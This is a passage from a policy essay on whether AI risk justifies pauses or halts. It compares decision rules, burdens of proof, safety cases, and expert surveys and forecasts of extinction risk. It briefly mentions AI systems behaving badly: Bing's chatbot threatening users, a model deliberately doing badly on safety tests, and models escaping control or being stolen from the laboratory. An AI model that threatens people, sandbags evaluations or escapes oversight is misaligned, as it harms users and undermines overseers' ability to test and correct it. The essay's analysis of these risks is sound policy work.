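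Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting it there. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be fatal, while setting it too low only loses benefits. The halt must also begin before anyone trains such a system, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Better methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year, so a limit that is safe now will not stay safe, which is why the treaty also bans some research.

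Scher and colleagues support the 10% claim by comparing AI with nuclear power and other hazardous industries, where governments impose strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison shows that governments should not accept a 10% risk of extinction, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths. But governments license nuclear reactors and make them safer, and seldom ban them. The case for a halt therefore also depends on the claim that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Someone who accepted the 10% figure but thought two years of safety research would remove most of the risk could reasonably prefer a much shorter pause.

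Scher and colleagues say that 10% is sufficient for a halt, but not that it is the lowest sufficient figure, so it is also not strictly an action threshold. The comparison with nuclear power suggests that they would act on a much lower figure.

### The dangers of restricting AI

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the principle is that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Requiring years of tests before approving a drug protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps dying patients from getting drugs that could help them. If any possible threat to health requires precaution, the principle forbids both approving the drug without those tests and delaying it to run them.

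He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. A loss from a new technology seems worse than missing out on an equal benefit. New dangers also attract more attention than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones kill more people.

The same problem arises when a pause delays medical benefits. If the delay causes 5,000 deaths, as in the earlier example, a rule against activities that might cause deaths forbids both the pause and the release. The patients would die of familiar diseases, and nobody could identify which of them the new treatment would have saved. A death from an AI-designed virus would be much more conspicuous, but that is no reason to give it more weight.

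A pause could also increase the risk of catastrophe by helping less careful rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival's has a 6% chance, and only the first system to be finished matters. If the careful developer is 80% likely to finish first, the overall risk is 2.8%. If pausing halves its own system's risk to 1% but leaves it only 30% likely to finish first, the overall risk rises to 4.5%.

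Some defenders of the principle reply that it applies only above a minimum level of evidence, but as Steel points out, the evidence that a precaution causes harm may also meet that minimum. Others say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that a government also acts when it regulates, so the harm a regulation causes counts in the same way.

Steel's own solution is to make the response proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Among consistent precautions, the efficient choice is the least costly. Steel adds that scientific uncertainty should not be an excuse for endless delay under any version of the principle.

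The rule "restrict anything that might cause deaths" applies to the model, but it also applies to the restriction, because delaying medicines might cause deaths. It therefore can't justify either choice. A narrower rule is "restrict anything that could plausibly kill a million people". The model in the opening case may meet that condition, but a three-month delay that causes 5,000 deaths does not, so a short pause passes the consistency test. If restricted release would give the same protection with less harm, it is the better choice because it is more efficient.

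That rule makes a halt of several decades harder to justify. If AI would otherwise have cured a major disease, the halt itself could plausibly cause a million deaths. A pause by one country may also fail the test if it lets a reckless rival take the lead, while an agreement that includes the rival may pass. Steel's method is weak because it lets people choose the version of the principle. Someone who wants a halt can raise the required harm from a million deaths to extinction. That change is defensible, but it needs an argument for why extinction is so much worse.

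Sunstein also supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. Where probabilities are unknown, he thinks the maximin rule makes most sense if one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the options' gains are not hugely different, and following the rule would not cause extremely large losses. He warns regulators to consider the best outcomes as well, since a new technology may bring "miracles".

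He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". He also says that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in health and wealth, so his principle seems to support strict safeguards more clearly than a complete halt.

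### Where precaution and expected value disagree

The earlier example of four actions shows how much the rules can differ. The table gives the total loss from each action when a pause causes a loss of 300 units by delaying an important medicine.

| Action | Cost if the danger is not real | Cost if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Plain release | **0** | 1,000 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 801 |
| Restricted release | 20 | 420 |
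| Pause | 300 | **400** |

Someone following maximin would pause, because the pause has a worst-case loss of 400 units, the lowest of any action. They would pause even if the danger were only 0.1% likely, although pausing loses just 20 fewer units than restricted release if the danger is real and 280 more if it isn't. Someone minimizing expected loss would pause only if the danger were more than 93.3% likely.

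Steel notes that some writers base the precautionary principle on a different rule, minimax regret, which limits how much worse a choice can turn out than the best choice would have been. Here that rule favours restricted release, which is never more than 20 units worse than the best action, while the pause can be 300 units worse. Expected value also favours restricted release at any credence between 4.75% and 93.3%. The two versions of the precautionary principle therefore recommend different actions, and the minimax regret version agrees with expected value at most credences.

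In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but describes four situations in which it is attractive. In the first, the worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely. In the second, it is unlikely but so bad that its expected cost is still high. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing as maximin in these two situations. In the third, very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can estimate the probabilities.

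A society can also reasonably give up a little more to avoid a catastrophe than the expected loss from it. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is only $19.80, and they buy insurance for the same reason. But few people would pay $1,000 to avoid that gamble, so this preference does not justify giving up an unlimited amount.

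A 10% risk of extinction is high enough to justify strong action under both approaches, but they can imply different lengths for a halt. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that a safe superintelligence would let everyone alive live far longer, and that a halt would remove the whole 10% risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, so after 14 years about 10% of those now alive would have died before the launch. If only their interests count, expected value favours a halt over an immediate launch only if the halt lasts less than 14 years. If future generations also count, it would favour waiting much longer, provided the halt did remove the risk.

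## Who must prove what, and what happens if nobody can

People who invoke the precautionary principle often demand that developers prove their systems safe. When evidence about AI is thin, who must prove what can matter more than the standard of proof.

### When the burden decides the result

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether the developer can release its biology model. The only laboratory trial was so small that the regulator still puts the probability of serious danger at 50%. If critics must prove danger, they fail whether the standard is 51%, 75% or 90%, and the release goes ahead. If the developer must prove safety, it fails at all three, and nobody outside the company gets the model. The outcome in this case depends on who has the burden of proof, not on which of the three standards the regulator uses.

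At other credences, both matter. If the developer must show safety at 90%, the model is restricted whenever the credence in danger is above 10%, whereas if critics must show danger at 90%, it isn't restricted until that credence reaches 90%.

| Standard of proof | Critics have the burden: restrict if danger is | Developer has the burden: restrict if danger is | Credences at which the burden decides |
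|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | More than 50% | 50% or more | Exactly 50% |
| At least 75% | 75% or more | More than 25% | Between 25% and 75% |
| At least 90% | 90% or more | More than 10% | Between 10% and 90% |
| At least 99% | 99% or more | More than 1% | Between 1% and 99% |

Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters more as the standard of proof rises. Someone who calls for "strong evidence" before any decision about AI has said very little unless they specify which claim the evidence must support.

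When officials cannot agree on how likely a claim is to be true, a burden of proof determines what they should do in the meantime. A supporter of expected value could reply that we need no burden of proof, because how bad each of the two errors would be already sets a threshold. But a regulator can use that threshold only if it has a credence to compare with it.

### The case for making developers prove safety

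The developer usually knows most about its own model and earns the revenue from releasing it, while an epidemic would mostly kill people who never paid for the model. It therefore seems fair for the developer to pay for the testing. A mistaken refusal can often be reversed later, but the harm from releasing a dangerous model may be permanent. This is a weaker reason for caution when patients would die because of the delay.

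A dispute over nuclear tests shows why it matters who holds the information. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an old case against French tests in the Pacific. France had moved the tests beneath coral atolls, and New Zealand feared that the rock would crack and leak radioactive waste into the sea. The court refused. In his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1995), Judge Christopher Weeramantry pointed out that France had all the information. According to New Zealand, France had allowed only three limited investigations at one atoll and none at the other, where it had set off the larger explosions. Weeramantry wrote that the first atoll might withstand a thousand more explosions or might be close to breaking.

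He thought international law already allowed the court to make France prove its tests safe, but he did not rely on that rule. He left the burden on New Zealand, asked only for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, and found that New Zealand had made one. New Zealand would also have accepted a ruling that France must assess the environmental impact before testing. If the tests were as safe as France said, the assessment would have confirmed it and New Zealand would have lost.

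*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies Weeramantry's reasoning to AI. It proposes that governments keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms, including any threat to human survival. Taken literally, that would require certainty, and no developer fully understands any large model. The article also concedes that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

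A trade dispute about beef had produced a similar answer in 1998. The European Communities, now part of the European Union, had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada objected. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel made the Europeans justify the ban from the start. The appeal judges said this was a mistake. The United States and Canada had to make a prima facie case against the ban, meaning one strong enough to win if unanswered, before the Europeans had to defend it.

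The Europeans also relied on the precautionary principle. The appeal judges replied that the principle does not by itself free a panel from the normal rules for interpreting a treaty, and this treaty required a risk assessment. They also said panels should remember that responsible governments often act cautiously when damage to health could be irreversible.

The treaty covers food safety and animal and plant health, so it would not govern a ban on an AI model. But the ruling suggests a reasonable standard, under which a government must study the particular risk it is restricting but need not prove that harm will happen. The panel gave little weight to general research on hormones and cancer because that research did not address the residues left in meat. By the same reasoning, a general argument about superintelligence would be a poor basis for banning a particular biology model.

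### What a drug maker has to show

Drug approval is a familiar example of putting the burden of proof on the maker. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and that it works. The company pays for the trials, which usually begin with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients.

Regulators can approve a cancer drug as "safe" despite severe side effects because the disease is worse. They can make that comparison because the company has to prove the drug's benefit as well as its safety. Under the same rule, an AI developer that claims its model will speed up cures would have to show that patients get treatments sooner with it than with older models.

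The comparison has limits. A drug trial exposes a small number of people who have agreed to take part, and doctors can stop it if patients fall ill, but nobody can run such a trial of an engineered epidemic. Even a large drug trial is too small to rule out rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies of it, the risk of death could still be as high as one in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable for a drug that treats a deadly disease, but a one in 1,000 chance that a release kills millions would be far too high.

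Regulators also approve a drug for particular diseases, whereas people use a general model for so many purposes that no developer could prove the benefit of each. A drug-style rule would suit restricted release better, because the developer could specify which laboratories will use the model and for what.

### Safety cases step by step

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *Safety Cases Explained* gives the example of a government that requires a developer to argue that its language model cannot help anyone build a bomb.

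For the biology model, a safety case might go as follows:

1. The developer claims that giving the model to 200 vetted laboratories for a year adds less than a one in ten thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack.
2. It divides this into smaller claims. Vetting keeps out nearly all attackers, filters stop most of those who get in, and staff notice misuse before anyone can finish a weapon.
3. It collects evidence for each one. For the filters, it hires a red team, a group of people who try to break them. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts like these is probably below 1%.
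4. It explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, it has to show that the red team was as skilled and determined as a real attacker, because a failure by amateurs would prove little.
5. Reviewers look for holes in the argument. They either return it to the writers or pass it to the person who decides, who can also send it back.

A developer could write all this for its own use and set its own limit on risk. *Affirmative safety* (2024) instead proposes that a regulator set the limit and that the developer show its risks are below it. The developer would need evidence about both the model and its own organisation, including how well the organisation guards its secrets and how it would respond to an emergency.

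The proof may also have to come before release. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The project would need a new safety case before each stage of development, because a model could be stolen or escape control while still in the laboratory. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), work on the safety case in other industries continues after the system goes into use.

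A safety case may not remain valid when another company starts using the model. The customer doesn't get the developer's staff and monitoring, so claims that depend on them no longer hold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, as makers of railway and car parts do, so that customers can build on it.

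The main difficulty is that nobody has known how to write a complete safety case for the most dangerous systems. In August 2024, *Safety cases at AISI*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, said that full cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reached the same conclusion two months later. In February 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the institute still did not know how to measure confidence in such arguments or whether a model might deliberately do badly on a test.

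The simplest safety case is an argument that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute published a template to show that developers could write part of a safety case for the models of that time. But Anthropic already assumes that Mythos 5.1 can help novices make biological weapons, so it cannot rely on lack of capability to rule out that danger. It has to show that its safeguards work against people trying to defeat them, which is much harder.

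Developers may also choose not to try. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* notes that Anthropic had not clearly committed to writing such cases, and that OpenAI's safety framework did not specifically require them.

Even a good safety case for every model could miss a danger that builds up across many of them. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares this with a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without trouble, until a shock they would once have survived brings down the whole system. If each new AI system adds only a little risk, each developer can truthfully say that its release makes almost no difference. Someone also has to make a safety case for all the systems together, and no single developer has a reason to do that.

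### Is a burden that nobody can meet a ban?

Nobody can yet prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so a law requiring that proof today would stop people building one, just as a ban would. Unlike a permanent ban, though, the law would give developers a reason to pay for safety research, because they could end the restriction by proving that their system is safe.

How hard a burden of proof is to meet depends on the claim. No one will ever show that a powerful model has no chance of causing a catastrophe, but a developer might be able to show that a year's use by 200 laboratories adds very little risk. A regulator can make clear which kind of claim it requires by describing in advance a set of results that would be enough. If it cannot describe any, it has in effect banned the technology and should defend the ban openly. If critics instead had to prove that a catastrophe will happen,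 and only a catastrophe could prove it, their burden would also be impossible to meet and developers could do as they like.

A public statement of October 2025, drafted by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, set out a standard of this kind. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, one of whom was Daron Acemoglu, whose economic model favoured slow adoption of AI.

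The signatories disagreed about whether this was a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for "a global ban". Both descriptions fit, because it is a ban now but would end if the two conditions were met.

As a standard of proof, the statement is demanding but vague. It does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, which scientists count, who would decide that they had agreed, or what level of risk is acceptable. Even if every expert agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 1%, it would be unclear whether the condition had been met. Bostrom's model would allow a launch at that level if safety research had become slow enough, while Price's limit of one in 10 million would rule it out.

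Public support is a different kind of condition because it shows that people consent to a system, not that the system is safe. People who will bear a risk have a good claim to a say in it. In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The poll does not support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because someone can want more regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

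### The case for making critics go first

In most of life, people may do what they like unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Those who apply this to AI want critics to show a specific path to harm before a government restricts the technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argues that AI's benefits are certain, while experts do not agree that it threatens human survival. He would postpone regulating that threat until regulators know more. The venture capitalist Martin Casado would keep to existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

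One advantage of this position is that an invention's maker does not have to disprove every disaster people can imagine, which would be impossible. Another is that a specific path to harm, unlike a general fear that AI will somehow go wrong, gives people something to test and block. For example, if the danger is that a novice could get laboratory advice from a model, researchers can run a trial with novices and the developer can filter the questions.

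For biological weapons, critics have described a path to harm, from getting the model's help to completing the laboratory work, and the remaining dispute is about how likely each step is. For superintelligence, the demand that critics describe such a path is harder to meet and also less reasonable. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will use. But critics would still have to show that a superintelligence would be an opponent, and the chess comparison gives no evidence of that.

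McGinnis also demands stronger evidence of risks than of benefits. He wants experts to agree on the danger before anyone acts on it, but he takes large benefits as certain, even though nobody has yet shown that AI gets medicines to patients sooner. Waiting for regulators to learn more works only if they learn it before the harm occurs.

Some philosophers have turned the demand around. Vredenburgh discusses an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. They consider four possibilities:

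- Technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- People ban it.
- Its goals turn out to be compatible with our survival.
- Safety measures hold it back.

Vredenburgh notes that this moves the burden of proof onto people who are confident that humanity will survive. This is useful because they must then say which of the four possibilities they are counting on. But the starting assumption is not evidence, and the argument depends on how likely each possibility is to save us, whichever side has the burden of proof. If each has a 50% chance of saving us when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is one in 16, or about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 41%.

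The burden of proof can also move during a dispute, as it did in the WTO case. With AI, critics would first have to produce enough evidence to require an answer, such as a test on which a model beats expert virologists. The developer would then have to supply a safety case. This spares developers from answering every imaginable fear and critics from proving that a catastrophe will happen. But it works only if someone outside the company can get that first evidence.

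### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if policymakers choose "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They asked for a catalogue of AI's risks, research on how much danger AI adds in each area, a catalogue of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to different circumstances.

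Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get. Developers decide what to publish, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in court. If critics have the burden of proof, a developer may be better off not looking for dangers.

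They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also object that the 2024 article did not list business affiliations for five of its 17 authors. Its website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such interests, but the interests do not show that the argument is wrong, and people without them also ask for strong evidence.

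Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. A process rule governs how they go about it, as a nutrition labelling requirement does. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce information. The paper lists 15 aims for process rules, including registering powerful models, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

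The two sides disagree less than it seems. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence for highly committal policies, and registering a model commits a government to very little. They also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, although they did not say what regulators should do about any of these. Both positions are consistent with setting a separate threshold for each action, low for a report and higher for a ban.

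The line between the two kinds of rule is less clear in practice. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registration practically negligible, which seems right. But if a developer has to wait three months for an outside assessment before every release, the process rule amounts to a three-month pause and needs the same evidence as one. Process rules could also lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people, which is a proper use of evidence.

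### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Collecting evidence takes time, which creates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late. The laboratory trial of novices, for example, tested models from mid-2025, but developers had stronger ones by the time the results came out in 2026. If a government waits for such a trial before every decision, its evidence will always be about an older model.

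When nobody can prove their case yet, courts and treaties can allow temporary measures. In 1973 the International Court of Justice ordered interim protection against the French nuclear tests before it decided whether it could hear the case. The treaty in the beef dispute lets a country adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as it looks for more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Europeans told the panel they were not relying on that rule.

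A temporary pause on an AI model could work in the same way. If the tests were still inconclusive when the pause was due to end, the burden of proof would again decide the outcome, so the original order should say who will bear it. The pause should continue if the developer kept outside testers away from the model, and end if the regulator had full access but never ran the tests it promised.

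## How far estimates of AI risk and benefit can be trusted

Anyone who uses a threshold needs a probability to compare with it. Test scores can support an estimate of a model's skill at virology questions, but estimates of the probability of human extinction come almost entirely from asking people, and their answers depend on who they are and how the researcher words the question.

### What AI researchers answer

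The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 of these researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

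The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) finds that the middle 90% of all the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Small changes in wording changed the results. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% when the question covered AI catastrophes from any cause. The first figure should not be higher, because every catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the gap could be partly chance.

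The same survey contains a much larger gap that chance cannot explain. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

The results also depend on who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but the worried members of each group may still have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate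 the method because they misunderstand it.

A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event who answered almost the same question before the speakers began.

The 2023 figures are now old, and newer evidence from researchers is patchy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects individual estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another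 prominent safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People who have worked in these labs may know things that outsiders don't, but reporters heard from them because they were alarmed enough to speak.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress. The two surveys differ too much to show whether researchers changed their minds, and a preference for slowing down is not an estimate of how likely harm is.

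### What forecasters answer

Forecasting researchers try to improve on one-off surveys by having participants debate and by choosing some of them for their past accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament of this kind from June to October 2022. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although they debated for months and were offered money for persuading others.

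The institute now questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The newest risk figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median experts' estimates for a catastrophe that AI causes were:

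| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine these estimates into one, we need the probability of rapid progress. If slow progress were the only alternative and that probability were 25%, the risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If the probability were 60%, the risk would be 6.8%.

According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The two numbers can differ, just as someone can expect a quarter of a jury to vote guilty without thinking the defendant is 25% likely to be guilty. The institute corrected the wording.

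Other figures are much higher because they describe a milder event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if nobody took extra precautions. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

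Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, since the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several headings. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability that at least one occurs would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

The two groups of experts disagree even after allowing for their different definitions. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 15% by 2031 from all kinds of AI risk. Saeri's experts gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Saeri's list of harms was broader, which may explain some of the difference.

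### The forecasts that we can check

Forecasters have predicted AI's abilities better than chance, but some recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked a panel how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

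Mathematics produced a bigger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at about 30% or less. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Few people who thought such a result 60% likely by 2040 can have expected it so soon, though the fact that it happened doesn't by itself make the 60% forecast wrong.

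This evidence bears on how much weight to give each of the two scenarios in the panel's table, though it doesn't test anyone's estimate of extinction. If experts have been underrating the speed of progress, they should give the rapid scenario more weight, and they estimate the risk by 2100 to be five times as high in that scenario.

### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction estimates should not be used in public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and that "the forecasters said 5%" is a poor one unless somebody can explain where the 5% came from.

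A forecaster could explain an estimate by counting similar past events. A car insurer does this with the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. There is no reference class for extinction through AI. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much of a guide to whether someone will build a superintelligence and lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large impacts occur. No comparable theory exists for technology and politics, so estimates of AI risk and benefit rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

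We might still trust a forecaster with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G calls a one-in-a-million risk 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, G is wrong on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to show that F is better is roughly

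1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule, and 1/ε⁶ under another.

For ε = 1%, that is a hundred million or a trillion forecasts. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

That conclusion is too strong because it depends on the even spread. A tester who picked only rare events would need far fewer events. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, G looks suspect by the 3/n rule for events that have never happened. But the tester could not show that skill at forecasting earthquakes and bank failures carries over to superintelligence, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

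Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that forecasters could also have reasons to guess too low, but set these aside because, they argue, whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the figures.

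They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They would rule out restricting AI development because they think it is likely to increase the danger.

### Why a refusal to estimate is still an estimate

One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it's hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Both points seem right.

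A more general reply is that every decision implies an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. In the earlier example of four actions with invented costs, plain release was the best choice only if the credence in danger was below 0.5%. An official who accepts those costs and approves plain release without naming a probability is acting as if the probability of danger were below 0.5%. If the official wrote that estimate into the decision, others could ask for the evidence.

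This reply shows that leaving the figure out does not make a decision neutral, but it doesn't make the 5% from a survey any more reliable. Sunstein remarks that his Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, and an implied number can be a bad one. An official who uses the survey figure still owes the public the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, and so does an official who approves a release, since the people exposed to the risk can ask for a reason as well.

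Another reader pointed out that the risk depends on what people do about it. If we were sure to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of dying from one would be close to zero, but that would not be a reason to cancel the deflection. Forecasters can partly fix this problem by stating which precautions they assume, since an estimate is of little use for a decision without that information.

Saeri and colleagues asked for two estimates for this reason. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The 9.5-point difference is the estimated reduction in risk from the precautions, which a threshold calculation needs. But the question did not specify the precautions, so the experts may have had different ones in mind.

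### Deciding with a range

A rough estimate of risk can be enough to rule out some options. Suppose a regulator can conclude from the evidence only that the risk is between 1% and 20%. With the costs in the example, monitoring is better than plain release above 0.5%, so at least monitoring is justified across the whole range. A pause is justified only above 26.7%, so the regulator can rule it out. The regulator still has to decide whether to restrict the release to vetted users, because the threshold for that is 4.75%, which falls within the range.

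The regulator can then compare how badly each action could turn out. The table gives each action's expected cost at both ends of the range, and the largest gap between that cost and the cost of the best action.

| Action | Cost at 1% | Cost at 20% | Largest excess over the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain release | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| Monitoring | 9 | 161 | 61 |
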